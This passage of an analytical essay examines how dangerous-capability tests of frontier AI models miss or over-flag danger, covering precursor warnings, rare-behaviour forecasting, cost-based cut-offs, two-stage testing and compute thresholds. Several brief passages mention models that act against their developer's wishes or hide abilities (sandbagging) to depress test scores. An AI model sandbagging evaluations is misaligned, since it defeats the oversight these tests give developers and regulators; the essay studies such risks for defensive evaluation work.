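If evaluators use the weaker tests from the table's first row for each of three abilities, and sound the alarm only when they have detected all three, the chance of a miss rises from 8% to 23%, again assuming independent errors. The paper instead takes the highest level that any one test demonstrates, which can miss dangers that arise only from a combination of abilities. Two abilities might each be at level 4 and be dangerous only together, and a test of either one would not show that. The paper warns that a combination of dangers can be more severe than each danger alone at the same level.

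The model also assumes that there are no false alarms and that a test gives the same result each time until somebody changes it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They also looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and found it hard to infer a sensitivity from either. The 8%, 41% and 82% are therefore illustrations, not estimates of how many real crossings go unnoticed. The finding that gaps in testing matter most just above the threshold is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the particular numbers.

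### Warnings from precursor abilities

Developers may also test for a precursor, a simpler ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. For instance, a model that can't find known security flaws presumably can't discover and exploit new ones. If each test clears the model for a certain amount of further growth, and developers test again before the model has grown that much, the tests cover its growth without gaps.

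Barnett and Thiergart argue that this scheme rests on assumptions that developers can't justify: that a precursor exists, that the tests can measure it, and that it appears well before the dangerous ability. If the gap is smaller than expected, both the precursor and the dangerous ability may arrive between one test and the next. More seriously, the precursor may give no warning, because a single change, such as a new training method or a better way of prompting, might bring out both abilities at once or the dangerous one first.

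Testing more often would solve the problem of a small gap between a precursor and the dangerous capability, but it wouldn't help when there is no precursor to detect. If 10% of dangerous capabilities arrive without their expected precursor, an alarm based on precursors alone will miss at least 10% of them, even if the developer tests every day.

How much a missed capability matters depends on the danger. For misuse by humans, the developer can still catch the dangerous ability by testing for it directly before release. Barnett and Thiergart are more worried about a model that acts against its developer's wishes, since training it and using it inside the company could do harm before release.

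### A forecast that worked on small models

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) offers the best evidence on the other side, though from models far smaller than the ones developers worry about. Howe studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in a text, such as predicting "Potter" after "Harry" when "Harry Potter" has already appeared once. Induction tends to arrive suddenly in training. Earlier research had identified a precursor, a component of the network that attends to the word just before the current one.

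Howe trained 30 small language models with identical settings and different random starting points. They acquired induction after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. Models that formed the precursor earlier also tended to acquire induction earlier (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the precursor came a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of the training. The models' average prediction error ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. A signal can therefore correlate highly with when a capability arrives and still be of little use as an alert, because it detects the change only as it happens.

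Howe also measured the false-alarm rate by training 15 models that could never learn induction, either because the training text had no repetition or because the network had too few layers. None set off the alarm. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on a wider network and on a different artificial language. Induction arrived within the predicted 300-step window in all 10 runs with the wider network and in 9 of 10 with the different language.

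The precursor gave warning before all 50 arrivals in the original runs and these two trials. By the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, and even that limit may be too low because the runs were similar to one another.

Howe also tried to break the rule and succeeded twice. In a language where the precursor was useful for another purpose, it formed in all 10 models that couldn't learn induction, causing a false alarm each time. Requiring an early improvement in the model's behaviour as well removed these false alarms. The fixed warning time also failed, because halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the alarm and induction. The gap was roughly proportional to the time to induction, with the alarm coming at about 84% of that time. A rule based on that proportion then predicted all five runs in a new trial.

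If a dangerous capability followed the same rule and arrived on the last day of a 90-day training run, the developer would get about two weeks' notice, but nobody has shown that any dangerous capability follows this rule. Howe's result covers one harmless ability with a precursor that researchers already understood, and Howe states that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Developers of the largest models also have only one training run of each kind and no blocked versions on which to measure false alarms. The trials were registered in Howe's own public code repository, and no outside party held the predictions.

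The study weakens the claim that sudden abilities are unpredictable in principle. It does not refute Barnett and Thiergart's main objection, because Howe knew which precursor to look for, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers will know.

### How well have experts done?

A developer with no precursor to watch can ask experts when they expect a capability to arrive. Results from the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys and forecasting tournaments suggest that the dates experts give can be years too late.

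In a survey the Institute published in 2025, most biosecurity experts expected that no AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio then checked and found that OpenAI's o3 had probably reached that level in April 2025. The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model had reached that level.

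General AI progress was also faster than forecast. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

These forecasts are about tests, and doing well on a virology test doesn't by itself make a model dangerous. Two forecasts that were too late also aren't enough to show that experts always predict dates that are too late. But a five-year error is far longer than a buffer of several months, so a developer shouldn't test less often because experts think a capability is a long way off.

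### From a small test to a large number of users

A model can also do something dangerous for the first time after release, without having changed, because so many people are using it. Testers try hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model receives billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting what behaviors will appear across the larger number of queries.

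Instead of recording only whether a query produced a harmful answer, they measured its elicitation probability, the chance that the model would give such an answer to that query. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but some are much larger than others, and the risk after release comes mainly from the largest. For many kinds of data, statistical theory predicts a regular pattern in the extremes. Here, if *p* is the highest probability to expect among *n* queries, the pattern is

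−ln *p* = *A* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *A* and *k* are constants. Jones and colleagues estimated them from the ten highest probabilities in each test and then extended the line to larger values of *n*.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The formula then predicts that the worst of 10,000 queries succeeds about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no successes.

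Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts were much further off.

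For a developer worried about misses, the direction of an error matters more than its size, because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the true probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities instead of the highest ten. This supports concentrating on the extremes, but if a developer released models whenever the forecast was just under the developer's limit, the true probability would still often exceed that limit. Requiring forecasts to be ten times lower than the limit would protect against underestimates of less than a factor of ten. At most 28% of forecasts would still be too low by more than that margin, and probably fewer, since some of the large errors were overestimates.

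That protection would hold only if users asked the same sorts of questions as the testers. Jones and colleagues drew both sets of queries from the same source, but a real attacker would change tactics after each refusal. They mostly measured the probability of one particular answer, because that takes little computation. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the method predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts, and was correct 75% of the time.

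The largest simulated release was also at most a few thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of queries would extend the line well beyond the data. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure after release, using users' real queries. The developer could then update the forecast as use grows and estimate how much longer the model can stay available at low risk.

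## Choosing a cut-off from the costs of the two errors

If testers can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, they can calculate the best cut-off instead of using a conventional one. They also need the base rate and the two score distributions. In the worked example, the best cut-off is much lower than most people would choose by eye.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a tester has seen a model's score and puts the probability that the model is dangerous at *p*. A miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*. Clearing the model then has an expected cost of *pM*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Flagging is cheaper when

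*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*.

Dividing both sides by *F* and writing *L* for the loss ratio, *M*/*F*, gives *pL* > 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

*p* > 1/(1 + *L*).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the tester flags any model that is more likely than not to be dangerous. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off falls to a probability of just under 1%, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, to about 0.1%. *Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) gives an equivalent rule for any problem with two unequal errors.

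The rule assigns no cost to correct decisions, but correctly flagging a dangerous model still costs money and may not remove all the danger. *M* should therefore be the harm that a flag would have prevented, minus the cost of acting on it.

To get a cut-off, the tester has to convert scores into probabilities. At a base rate of 5%, the odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 19 before the test. A score of *x* multiplies those odds by the height of the dangerous curve at *x* divided by the height of the harmless curve, which is e^(2*x* − 2) when *d* = 2. The best cut-off is the score at which the new odds equal 1 to *L*:

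(1/19) × e^(2*c* − 2) = 1/*L*.

For *L* = 100, this gives *c* = 1 + ½ ln(0.19), or about 0.17. For any separation *d* and base rate *b*, the formula is

*c* = *d*/2 − (1/*d*) ln[*Lb*/(1 − *b*)].

A cut-off of 0.17 corresponds to a score of about 42% on the original scale, just above the harmless models' average of 40%. It misses 3.4% of dangerous models and flags 43% of harmless ones. With *L* = 1,000, the cut-off falls to −0.98, a score of 30%. The test then misses only 0.14% of dangerous models but flags 84% of harmless ones.

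The regulator with 200 models can check that this is worthwhile by measuring all costs in false alarms. With *L* = 100, a cut-off of 0.17 produces on average about 82 false alarms and a third of a miss, for a total cost of 116. The midpoint cut-off costs 189, and flagging all 200 models without testing them would cost 190, so at this loss ratio a regulator using the midpoint gets almost no benefit from the test.

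The base rate matters as much as the loss ratio, and testers rarely know it. The next table halves and doubles it.

| Base rate | Cut-off (*L* = 100) | Misses | False alarms | Cut-off (*L* = 1,000) | Misses | False alarms |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5% | 0.53 | 7.1% | 30% | −0.62 | 0.44% | 73% |
| 5% | 0.17 | 3.4% | 43% | −0.98 | 0.14% | 84% |
| 10% | −0.20 | 1.4% | 58% | −1.36 | 0.04% | 91% |

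The formula depends only on *L* multiplied by the prior odds of danger, so doubling the base rate lowers the cut-off by almost the same amount as doubling *L*. Two people who agree about the harm can therefore want different cut-offs if one thinks 5% of new models are dangerous and the other thinks 10%. The best cut-off should also fall over time if a growing share of new models is dangerous.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies the same reasoning to tests that find no failures. A clean result justifies release only if its likelihood ratio is at most 1/(*L* × prior odds of danger). With a loss ratio *L* of 100 and even prior odds, the likelihood ratio must be at most 0.01. According to the earlier table of clean results, that takes 915 trials when the dangerous model's failure rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. If the prior probability of danger is 5%, about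 330 and 33,000 trials are enough. At that base rate, a developer with a loss ratio below 19 could release the model without testing it.

### Fixing the miss rate first

Some regulators will not want to put a number on the harm from a catastrophe. The main alternative is the Neyman–Pearson rule. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes the version for cases where a miss is the worse error. The tester first sets a maximum miss rate, then chooses whichever method within that limit gives the fewest false alarms.

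With a single test score, this means using the highest cut-off that keeps misses within the limit. In the worked example, a 1% limit gives a cut-off of −0.33 and a false-alarm rate of 63%. The tester can find this cut-off without a loss ratio, a base rate or even the scores of harmless models.

The two rules are more alike than they look. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best way to stay within such a limit is to flag a model when its likelihood ratio is high enough, and the expected-cost rule does the same thing. The rules differ only in how they set the required ratio. Every maximum miss rate therefore corresponds to some loss ratio, at which the two rules choose the same cut-off:

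| Maximum miss rate | False alarms | Matching *L* at 2.5% base rate | Matching *L* at 5% | Matching *L* at 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 24% | 68 | 33 | 16 |
| 5% | 36% | 140 | 69 | 33 |
| 1% | 63% | 550 | 270 | 130 |
| 0.1% | 86% | 2,600 | 1,200 | 590 |

A regulator who limits the miss rate to 1% when the base rate is 5% implicitly treats one miss as 270 times as bad as a false alarm.

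The two rules respond differently to changes in the base rate and in the quality of the test. If the base rate doubles, the cut-off falls under the expected-cost rule but stays the same under the Neyman–Pearson rule. If the test improves to a separation of four standard deviations, a 1% limit on misses produces 4.7% false alarms. Under the expected-cost rule, a tester with a loss ratio of 270 would use a lower cut-off, accepting 9% false alarms to reduce misses to 0.4%. The Neyman–Pearson rule excludes this trade-off because it assigns no value to reducing misses below the limit.

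I think a fixed limit still suits most regulators better. Feng and colleagues point out that assigning costs can be difficult or even immoral, and that experts often can't supply them. *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) adds that costs are harder to interpret than limits on error rates. A limit also doesn't require developers and regulators to agree on a base rate, and it is the same for every developer.

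Feng and colleagues mention a common way to avoid choosing costs, which is to set the loss ratio equal to the number of common cases for each rare one. At a 5% base rate, this gives *L* = 19, which puts the cut-off exactly at the midpoint, where the miss rate is 15.9%. The method works badly here because the ratio depends on how rare dangerous models are, not on how much harm they could do.

A regulator that chooses a limit should still calculate the loss ratio that the limit implies, as a check. If everyone on its board thinks a miss is at least 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a 1% limit is too loose at a 5% base rate. The limit is a target for the true miss rate, which nobody can observe directly. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) explains that a method built from data can at best meet such a limit with high probability.

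### Where a tolerable miss rate could come from

A regulator could derive the cut-off from the amount of risk that society is willing to accept. Koessler and colleagues propose a similar method for setting capability thresholds. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, then models how an AI system could cause harm, and finally identifies the capabilities that would raise the risk above that threshold.

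The same approach works for miss rates. Suppose *D* dangerous models take the test each year, the test misses a share *m* of them, and each missed model has a chance *h* of causing a catastrophe within a year. If the risk is small, the yearly chance of a catastrophe from missed models is about *D* × *m* × *h*. To keep it below a limit *R*, the miss rate has to be at most

*m* = *R*/(*Dh*).

Other industries offer some values for *R*, but these vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of official limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, a British body treats a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and a chance of 1 in a million as acceptable. A Swiss office sets the acceptable level for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in 100 billion.

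The next table uses the two British figures and a looser limit of 1 in 1,000, and assumes ten dangerous models a year.

| Chance that a missed model causes a catastrophe | Limit of 1 in 1,000 a year | Limit of 1 in 10,000 | Limit of 1 in a million |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

If each missed model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the miss rate must be 0.1% or less to keep the risk out of the British "unacceptable" range. The test in the worked example can achieve that only by flagging 86% of harmless models. To reach the acceptable level, it would have to flag about 99% of them, so the test can't usefully keep the risk that low by itself.

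Dangerous models that the test catches also add to the total risk unless their safeguards are perfect, so a low miss rate won't keep that risk within the limit if the safeguards are weak. If all ten dangerous models were caught and released with safeguards, the chance of each causing a catastrophe would have to be below 1 in 100,000 to keep the total below 1 in 10,000.

The tolerable miss rate also depends on which hazards the limit covers and over what period. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards in a rocket launch, and later replaced the separate limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If an AI limit is split equally among biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, the tolerable miss rate for each is a third of what it would be if the limit covered that hazard alone. A one-year limit might leave out biological weapons altogether,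 since developing one can take several years.

*h* is the least reliable number in the calculation because there have been few incidents to learn from and estimates rest mostly on models and expert judgement. A tenfold error in *h* changes the tolerable miss rate tenfold. Koessler and colleagues also worry that companies would produce conveniently low estimates. They suggest asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. This makes the final estimate harder to manipulate, but small biases still multiply. If five assessors each gave two thirds of the true probability for their step, the combined estimate would be 13% of the true value.

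Because of these problems, I would use a miss rate derived this way only to judge whether the answer is closer to 10% or to 0.1%. That is still enough to rule out the midpoint cut-off's 16% miss rate in every cell of the table.

### Later proposals

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) tried to make the limits more precise in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, which describes intolerable levels for eight kinds of risk, mostly in words. For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet or technical manuals. They define "substantial" as more than merely detectable, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

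As a safety margin, Raman and colleagues suggest a threshold halfway to the level of human experts for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. This would be strict in practice if "halfway" means half the experts' score, because the cut-off on the laboratory-protocol test in METR's template would then be 39.5%, well below GPT-4o's score. Raman and colleagues also want evaluators to collect more data when the confidence interval for a model's effect overlaps the threshold, instead of relying on the average alone.

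*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by some of the same researchers, argues that thresholds should be numbers with stated uncertainty. It recommends Bayesian networks, which link many uncertain factors in a diagram and update the probabilities as evidence arrives. Such a network could in principle supply *h*. The paper applies the method to phishing but does not propose a definite threshold.

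Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, come closest to providing what the expected-cost rule needs. They calculate the yearly harm from each type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from a success. They subtract the harm that would happen without AI to get the model's contribution, then adjust that figure for how the developer releases the model, since users can copy open weights and remove the safeguards.

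This adjustment can change the best cut-off considerably. Suppose *L* is 100 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers. If publishing the weights would make a miss five times as harmful, *L* rises to 500 and the cut-off falls from 0.17 to −0.64. If limiting access to trusted customers would make a miss a fifth as harmful, *L* falls to 20 and the cut-off rises to 0.97, close to the midpoint. A developer could therefore reasonably clear the same model for one kind of release and flag it for another.

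Anterola and colleagues present their numbers for hacking as illustrations, and the underlying data are rough. They start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of harm a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support any number. This gap is serious because biological weapons are among the main reasons for wanting a low miss rate.

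*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found in September that most definitions in the field are still in words rather than numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers also measure added risk against different baselines, so two companies with the same number might mean different things by it.

### If the costs are guesses

The most obvious objection to the expected-cost rule is that *L* is made up. The earlier illustration set *L* at 100 by comparing a 1% chance of $200 billion of damage with a $20 million false alarm. But laws in California and New York define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. A 1% chance of $1 billion of damage has an expected cost of $10 million, so *L* would be 0.5 and a miss would cost less than a false alarm.

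That is a huge range, and no formula can narrow it. But a tester doesn't need a precise figure. Suppose the true loss ratio is 100 and the regulator with 200 models uses the wrong one:

| Loss ratio used | Total cost, in false alarms | Extra cost compared with the best cut-off |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 266 | 130% |
| 50 | 126 | 9% |
| 100 | 116 | none |
| 200 | 123 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 160 | 39% |

Misjudging *L* by a factor of two hardly matters. A tenfold error leads to large losses, but overestimating *L* causes much smaller losses than underestimating it. In this example, a regulator who can't decide between 100 and 1,000 should lean towards the higher figure.

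Every cut-off implies a loss ratio, even if nobody explicitly chooses one. Under the Anthropic policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was far enough below a capability threshold. They were weighing the same two errors, but nobody outside the company could see how much weight they gave each.

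The best cut-off also depends on who weighs the two errors, because a developer bears most of the loss from a false alarm, while the public suffers most of the harm from a miss. If the developer would bear only 5% of that harm, its private loss ratio is 5 when society's is 100. The developer's best cut-off would then miss 37% of dangerous models. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have better incentives, and more legitimacy, to set the limits. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set them.

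### When nearly everything gets flagged

A critic who accepts the rule could still object that, if a catastrophe is bad enough, *L* becomes so large that the tester flags almost every model. At *L* = 1,000, the regulator's loss with the test is equivalent to 173 false alarms, only 9% less than the 190 from flagging every model. At *L* = 10,000, the test reduces the loss by less than 1%.

This shows that the test is too weak for the decision, but I don't think it refutes the rule. With *L* = 1,000, increasing the separation from two to three standard deviations would reduce the false-alarm rate from 84% to 43%, and a separation of four would reduce it to 16%. A second test for the flagged models could also help. If no better test exists, the developer may do better to put safeguards on every model and save the cost of testing.

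The objection is stronger against people who refuse any trade-off. Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks "absolute" and say no benefit could justify giving up reasonable efforts to avoid them. Taken literally, this would make *L* infinite, and since no test can bring the probability of danger to zero, the tester would have to flag every model. Raman and colleagues avoid this in practice by saying that a threshold shouldn't be so low that any detectable effect counts as intolerable, partly because that would discourage developers from building sensitive tests.

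### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm can delay a useful product, and the public may lose more than the developer does. If the model would have sped up medical research, the true cost might be $200 million instead of $20 million. That would reduce *L* from 100 to 10 and raise the cut-off to 1.32. The expected-cost rule can include these lost benefits, but someone has to estimate them. Koessler and colleagues warn that company revenue is a poor guide, because it leaves out much of the value of scientific advances.

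The cost also depends on how the developer responds to a flag. Raman and colleagues stress that crossing a threshold need not stop a model's development or release. A developer can use different cut-offs for different responses. Suppose extra monitoring costs $1 million and, if the model is dangerous, prevents $500 million of expected harm after subtracting that cost. Holding the model back costs $150 million and prevents another $1.5 billion, again after subtracting its cost. The loss ratios are 500 and 10, so in the original marks the developer should add monitoring at about 34% and hold the model back at about 53%.

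Frequent false alarms could also lead reviewers to ignore flags and approve flagged models with little scrutiny. Gekker and colleagues raised a similar concern about overly strict evaluations. With *L* = 100 and a 5% base rate, only about one flag in ten is correct, compared with more than one in five at the midpoint cut-off.

If reviewers dismissed correct flags often enough, the lower cut-off would be pointless. It misses 3.4% of dangerous models, while the midpoint misses 15.9%. Reviewers would erase that difference if they dismissed 13% of the correct flags at the lower cut-off and none at the midpoint. It is hard to say whether AI developers would be this careless, but Anthropic's decision to discount its virology flags, whether or not it was right, suggests that the worry is realistic.

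A developer can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what each flag will trigger and making the response automatic. This works better for responses that take little effort, such as monitoring, than for burdensome ones, where somebody will want to dispute the result.

### Safeguards that make a miss less costly

Developers can also argue that they don't need such a low miss rate because the test isn't their only protection. This is often true, and the rule accounts for it. If safeguards on all models, including cleared ones, make a miss a tenth as harmful, *L* falls from 100 to 10. The best cut-off then misses 25% of dangerous models and flags only 9% of harmless ones. The expected harm from misses still falls by about a quarter, because each miss does a tenth of the damage.

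But safeguards can justify a higher cut-off only if they are present on cleared models. If a developer adds its strongest protections only after a model is flagged, a dangerous model that the test misses won't have them.

The argument also depends on the safeguards working. If they fail completely, a developer using the higher cut-off should expect more than seven times as much harm from misses as one using the cut-off for *L* = 100. Raman and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that users could easily get around nearly all model safeguards, so they recommend leaving safeguards out of some thresholds. Their warning applies most strongly to open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the model.

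## Two-stage testing and the "cannot rule out" rule

A developer may be unwilling to use a low cut-off if every flag means delay and extra safeguards, but the same cut-off is much easier to accept if a flag only sends the model to a second, more exact test. Doctors take this approach when they follow a cheap screening test with a biopsy.

Suppose the regulator with 200 models gives them all the test from the worked example, with the cut-off at −0.33. The test misses 1% of dangerous models and flags about 119 of the 190 harmless ones. The flagged models then take a second test that separates dangerous from harmless models by four standard deviations instead of two, again with a 1% miss rate. If the two tests' errors are independent, only about 6 harmless models are still flagged.

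The next table shows the cost of this, using the earlier illustrative figures of $20 million for a false alarm and $2 billion for a miss, and assuming each second test costs $5 million.

| Plan | Miss rate | False alarms | Second tests | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First test only | 1% | 119 | 0 | $2.6 billion |
| Second test for flagged models | 2% | 6 | 129 | $1.2 billion |
| Second test for every model | 1% | 9 | 200 | $1.4 billion |

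Two-stage testing is cheapest here, but it misses twice as many dangerous models as either test alone. If the second test cost less than about $1.9 million, the regulator would do better to give it to every model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a version of this arrangement. It pairs automated tests, which can keep up with frequent releases, with occasional "deeper dives" that check whether the automated tests are still valid. That check matters because a developer who gives the second test only to models flagged by the first will never learn which dangerous models the first test missed.

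### How the errors combine

In a two-stage scheme, both tests have to flag a model before the developer treats it as dangerous. If the first test misses 5% of dangerous models and the second misses 10%, and the errors are independent, the scheme catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of dangerous models and misses 14.5%. The developer could instead run both tests on every model and act on either flag, which would miss 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of dangerous models.

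Independence matters much more for the second rule. Suppose that every dangerous model the first test misses also gets past the second.

| Rule | Misses, independent errors | Misses, coinciding errors | False alarms, independent errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both tests must flag | 14.5% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Either flag is enough | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

(The false-alarm column assumes separations of two standard deviations for the first test and three for the second.)

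When the two tests' errors coincide, the second test catches nothing that the first one missed, and the miss rate under the either-flag rule is ten times higher than it would be if the errors were independent. A developer who multiplies the two miss rates and reports 0.5% is assuming independence, which is probably false.

### Why tests of one model fail together

Two tests of the same model usually share testers, tools and a budget. If the model refuses dangerous questions, hides its ability or runs in a poor scaffold, its scores can drop on both. Suppose that both tests miss the same 4% of dangerous models for reasons like these, and that their remaining errors are independent. If one test misses 5% of dangerous models overall and the other misses 10%, the either-flag rule would still miss 4.1%.

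OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) contains a small real example. While SecureBio was testing the agent, which can browse the web and run code, the product apparently changed. It began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds instead of working through long chains of searches and reasoning. It scored below the older o3 model on selected questions from two tests, one on human pathogens and one on molecular biology. On a third set of ten questions, which depended on searching the literature, the agent got 4 right, while o3 averaged 1.5. A tester who saw only the first two results might have concluded that the agent was no more dangerous than o3.

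A shared cause can affect some tests more than others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or deflected 30% of the questions on one biology test, which explained an apparent dip in its score. On the other biology tests, all the models did so less than 4% of the time.

OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. This removes one shared cause of misses but causes some false alarms, since a harmless model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. If OpenAI finds that a model is sandbagging, its framework requires either an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without sandbagging.

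Adding a different kind of test would help more than adding another of the same kind. A second set of multiple-choice questions, run with the same tools, has most of the same weaknesses as the first. Experts working with the model for several hours are more likely to notice that it has stopped searching.

### Training compute as a first filter

The European Union's AI Act uses a much cruder first filter. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, roughly what a thousand of Nvidia's A100 chips could perform in a year at full speed. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 American executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers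 models subject to the European law, depends on legal compute thresholds, unlike the company's Preparedness Framework.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a filter while calling it a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, which tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. Each of these relationships is imperfect, and chaining them weakens the link between compute and risk. If each of the three correlations were 0.8 in magnitude and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between the two would be about 0.5.

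Some dangerous models will therefore fall below the compute threshold. A small model could be dangerous in one area, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more training compute. If the gain is tenfold, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match an unimproved one trained with 10^25. The Act's recitals suggest adding fine-tuning compute to the total, but fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much compute as the main run, so this would rarely bring a model over the threshold.

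This problem has probably grown since 2024. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said that advances in reasoning could "unlock new capabilities without as much training."

Heim and Koessler accept these misses because the compute threshold is only a first filter. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when no capability test can be run, and outsiders can verify it without seeing the model's design. The threshold is also hard to cheat, because a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas it could lower a benchmark score on purpose without losing much real ability. A model that crosses the threshold mainly gets more scrutiny, so a false alarm does little harm. Heim and Koessler would use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model finally needs, and would let a developer drop any precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

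Critics such as Sara Hooker doubt that compute tracks risk well enough even for this, and expect any fixed threshold to go out of date quickly. Heim and Koessler reply that the relationship will probably weaken gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust. But they admit that it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while cheaper chips are a reason to raise it because they bring smaller companies within its scope.

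Their defence deals better with false alarms than with misses. A later capability test can clear a harmless model that crossed the threshold, but a dangerous model below the threshold may never be tested. The Act partly covers this gap by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This power helps only if somebody notices the smaller model, and nobody can calculate how often that will happen.

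Regulators could also filter by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. That definition wouldn't become obsolete as algorithms improved, but it would eventually exclude a dangerous model because newer models performed better.

### Flag, clear or "cannot rule out"

Some results will be ambiguous no matter how many tests a developer runs. The developer can acknowledge this by using two cut-offs. It clears models that score below the lower one, flags models that score above the upper one, and reports that it cannot rule out danger for those in between. The miss rate depends largely on how the developer treats this middle group.

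In the worked example, suppose the developer rules danger out below the score that 99% of dangerous models reach, and rules it in at or above the score that only 1% of harmless models reach. These cut-offs are −0.33 and 2.33, or about 37% and 63% in the original marks. About 62% of the dangerous models and 62% of the harmless models score between them.

If the developer treats those models as safe until somebody proves otherwise, it misses 63% of dangerous models. Requiring proof of safety instead lowers the miss rate to 1%, with the same test and the same scores.

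The "cannot rule out" rule therefore produces the same misses and false alarms as a low cut-off. Because the same share of the dangerous and non-dangerous groups falls in the middle, a middling score leaves the probability of danger at the base rate of 5%, and 19 out of 20 precautionary ratings will be false alarms. Those ratings would still be justified if the loss from a miss were more than 19 times the loss from a false alarm.

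One practical advantage of the label is that it can be temporary. A developer can apply safeguards immediately and continue testing. With the more exact test from the start of this section, fewer than 4% of models in each group would fall between the two cut-offs.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold "or if we have not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below it. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

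Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the first use of the stricter level. The company had found Claude Sonnet 3.7 far enough below the threshold not to need the stricter protections, but it expected later models to get close and began preparing the protections before knowing whether they were needed. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on some tests, and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried, so Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for the protections. It released the model in May 2025 with classifiers that block a narrow range of material on biological weapons and with tighter security against theft of the weights.

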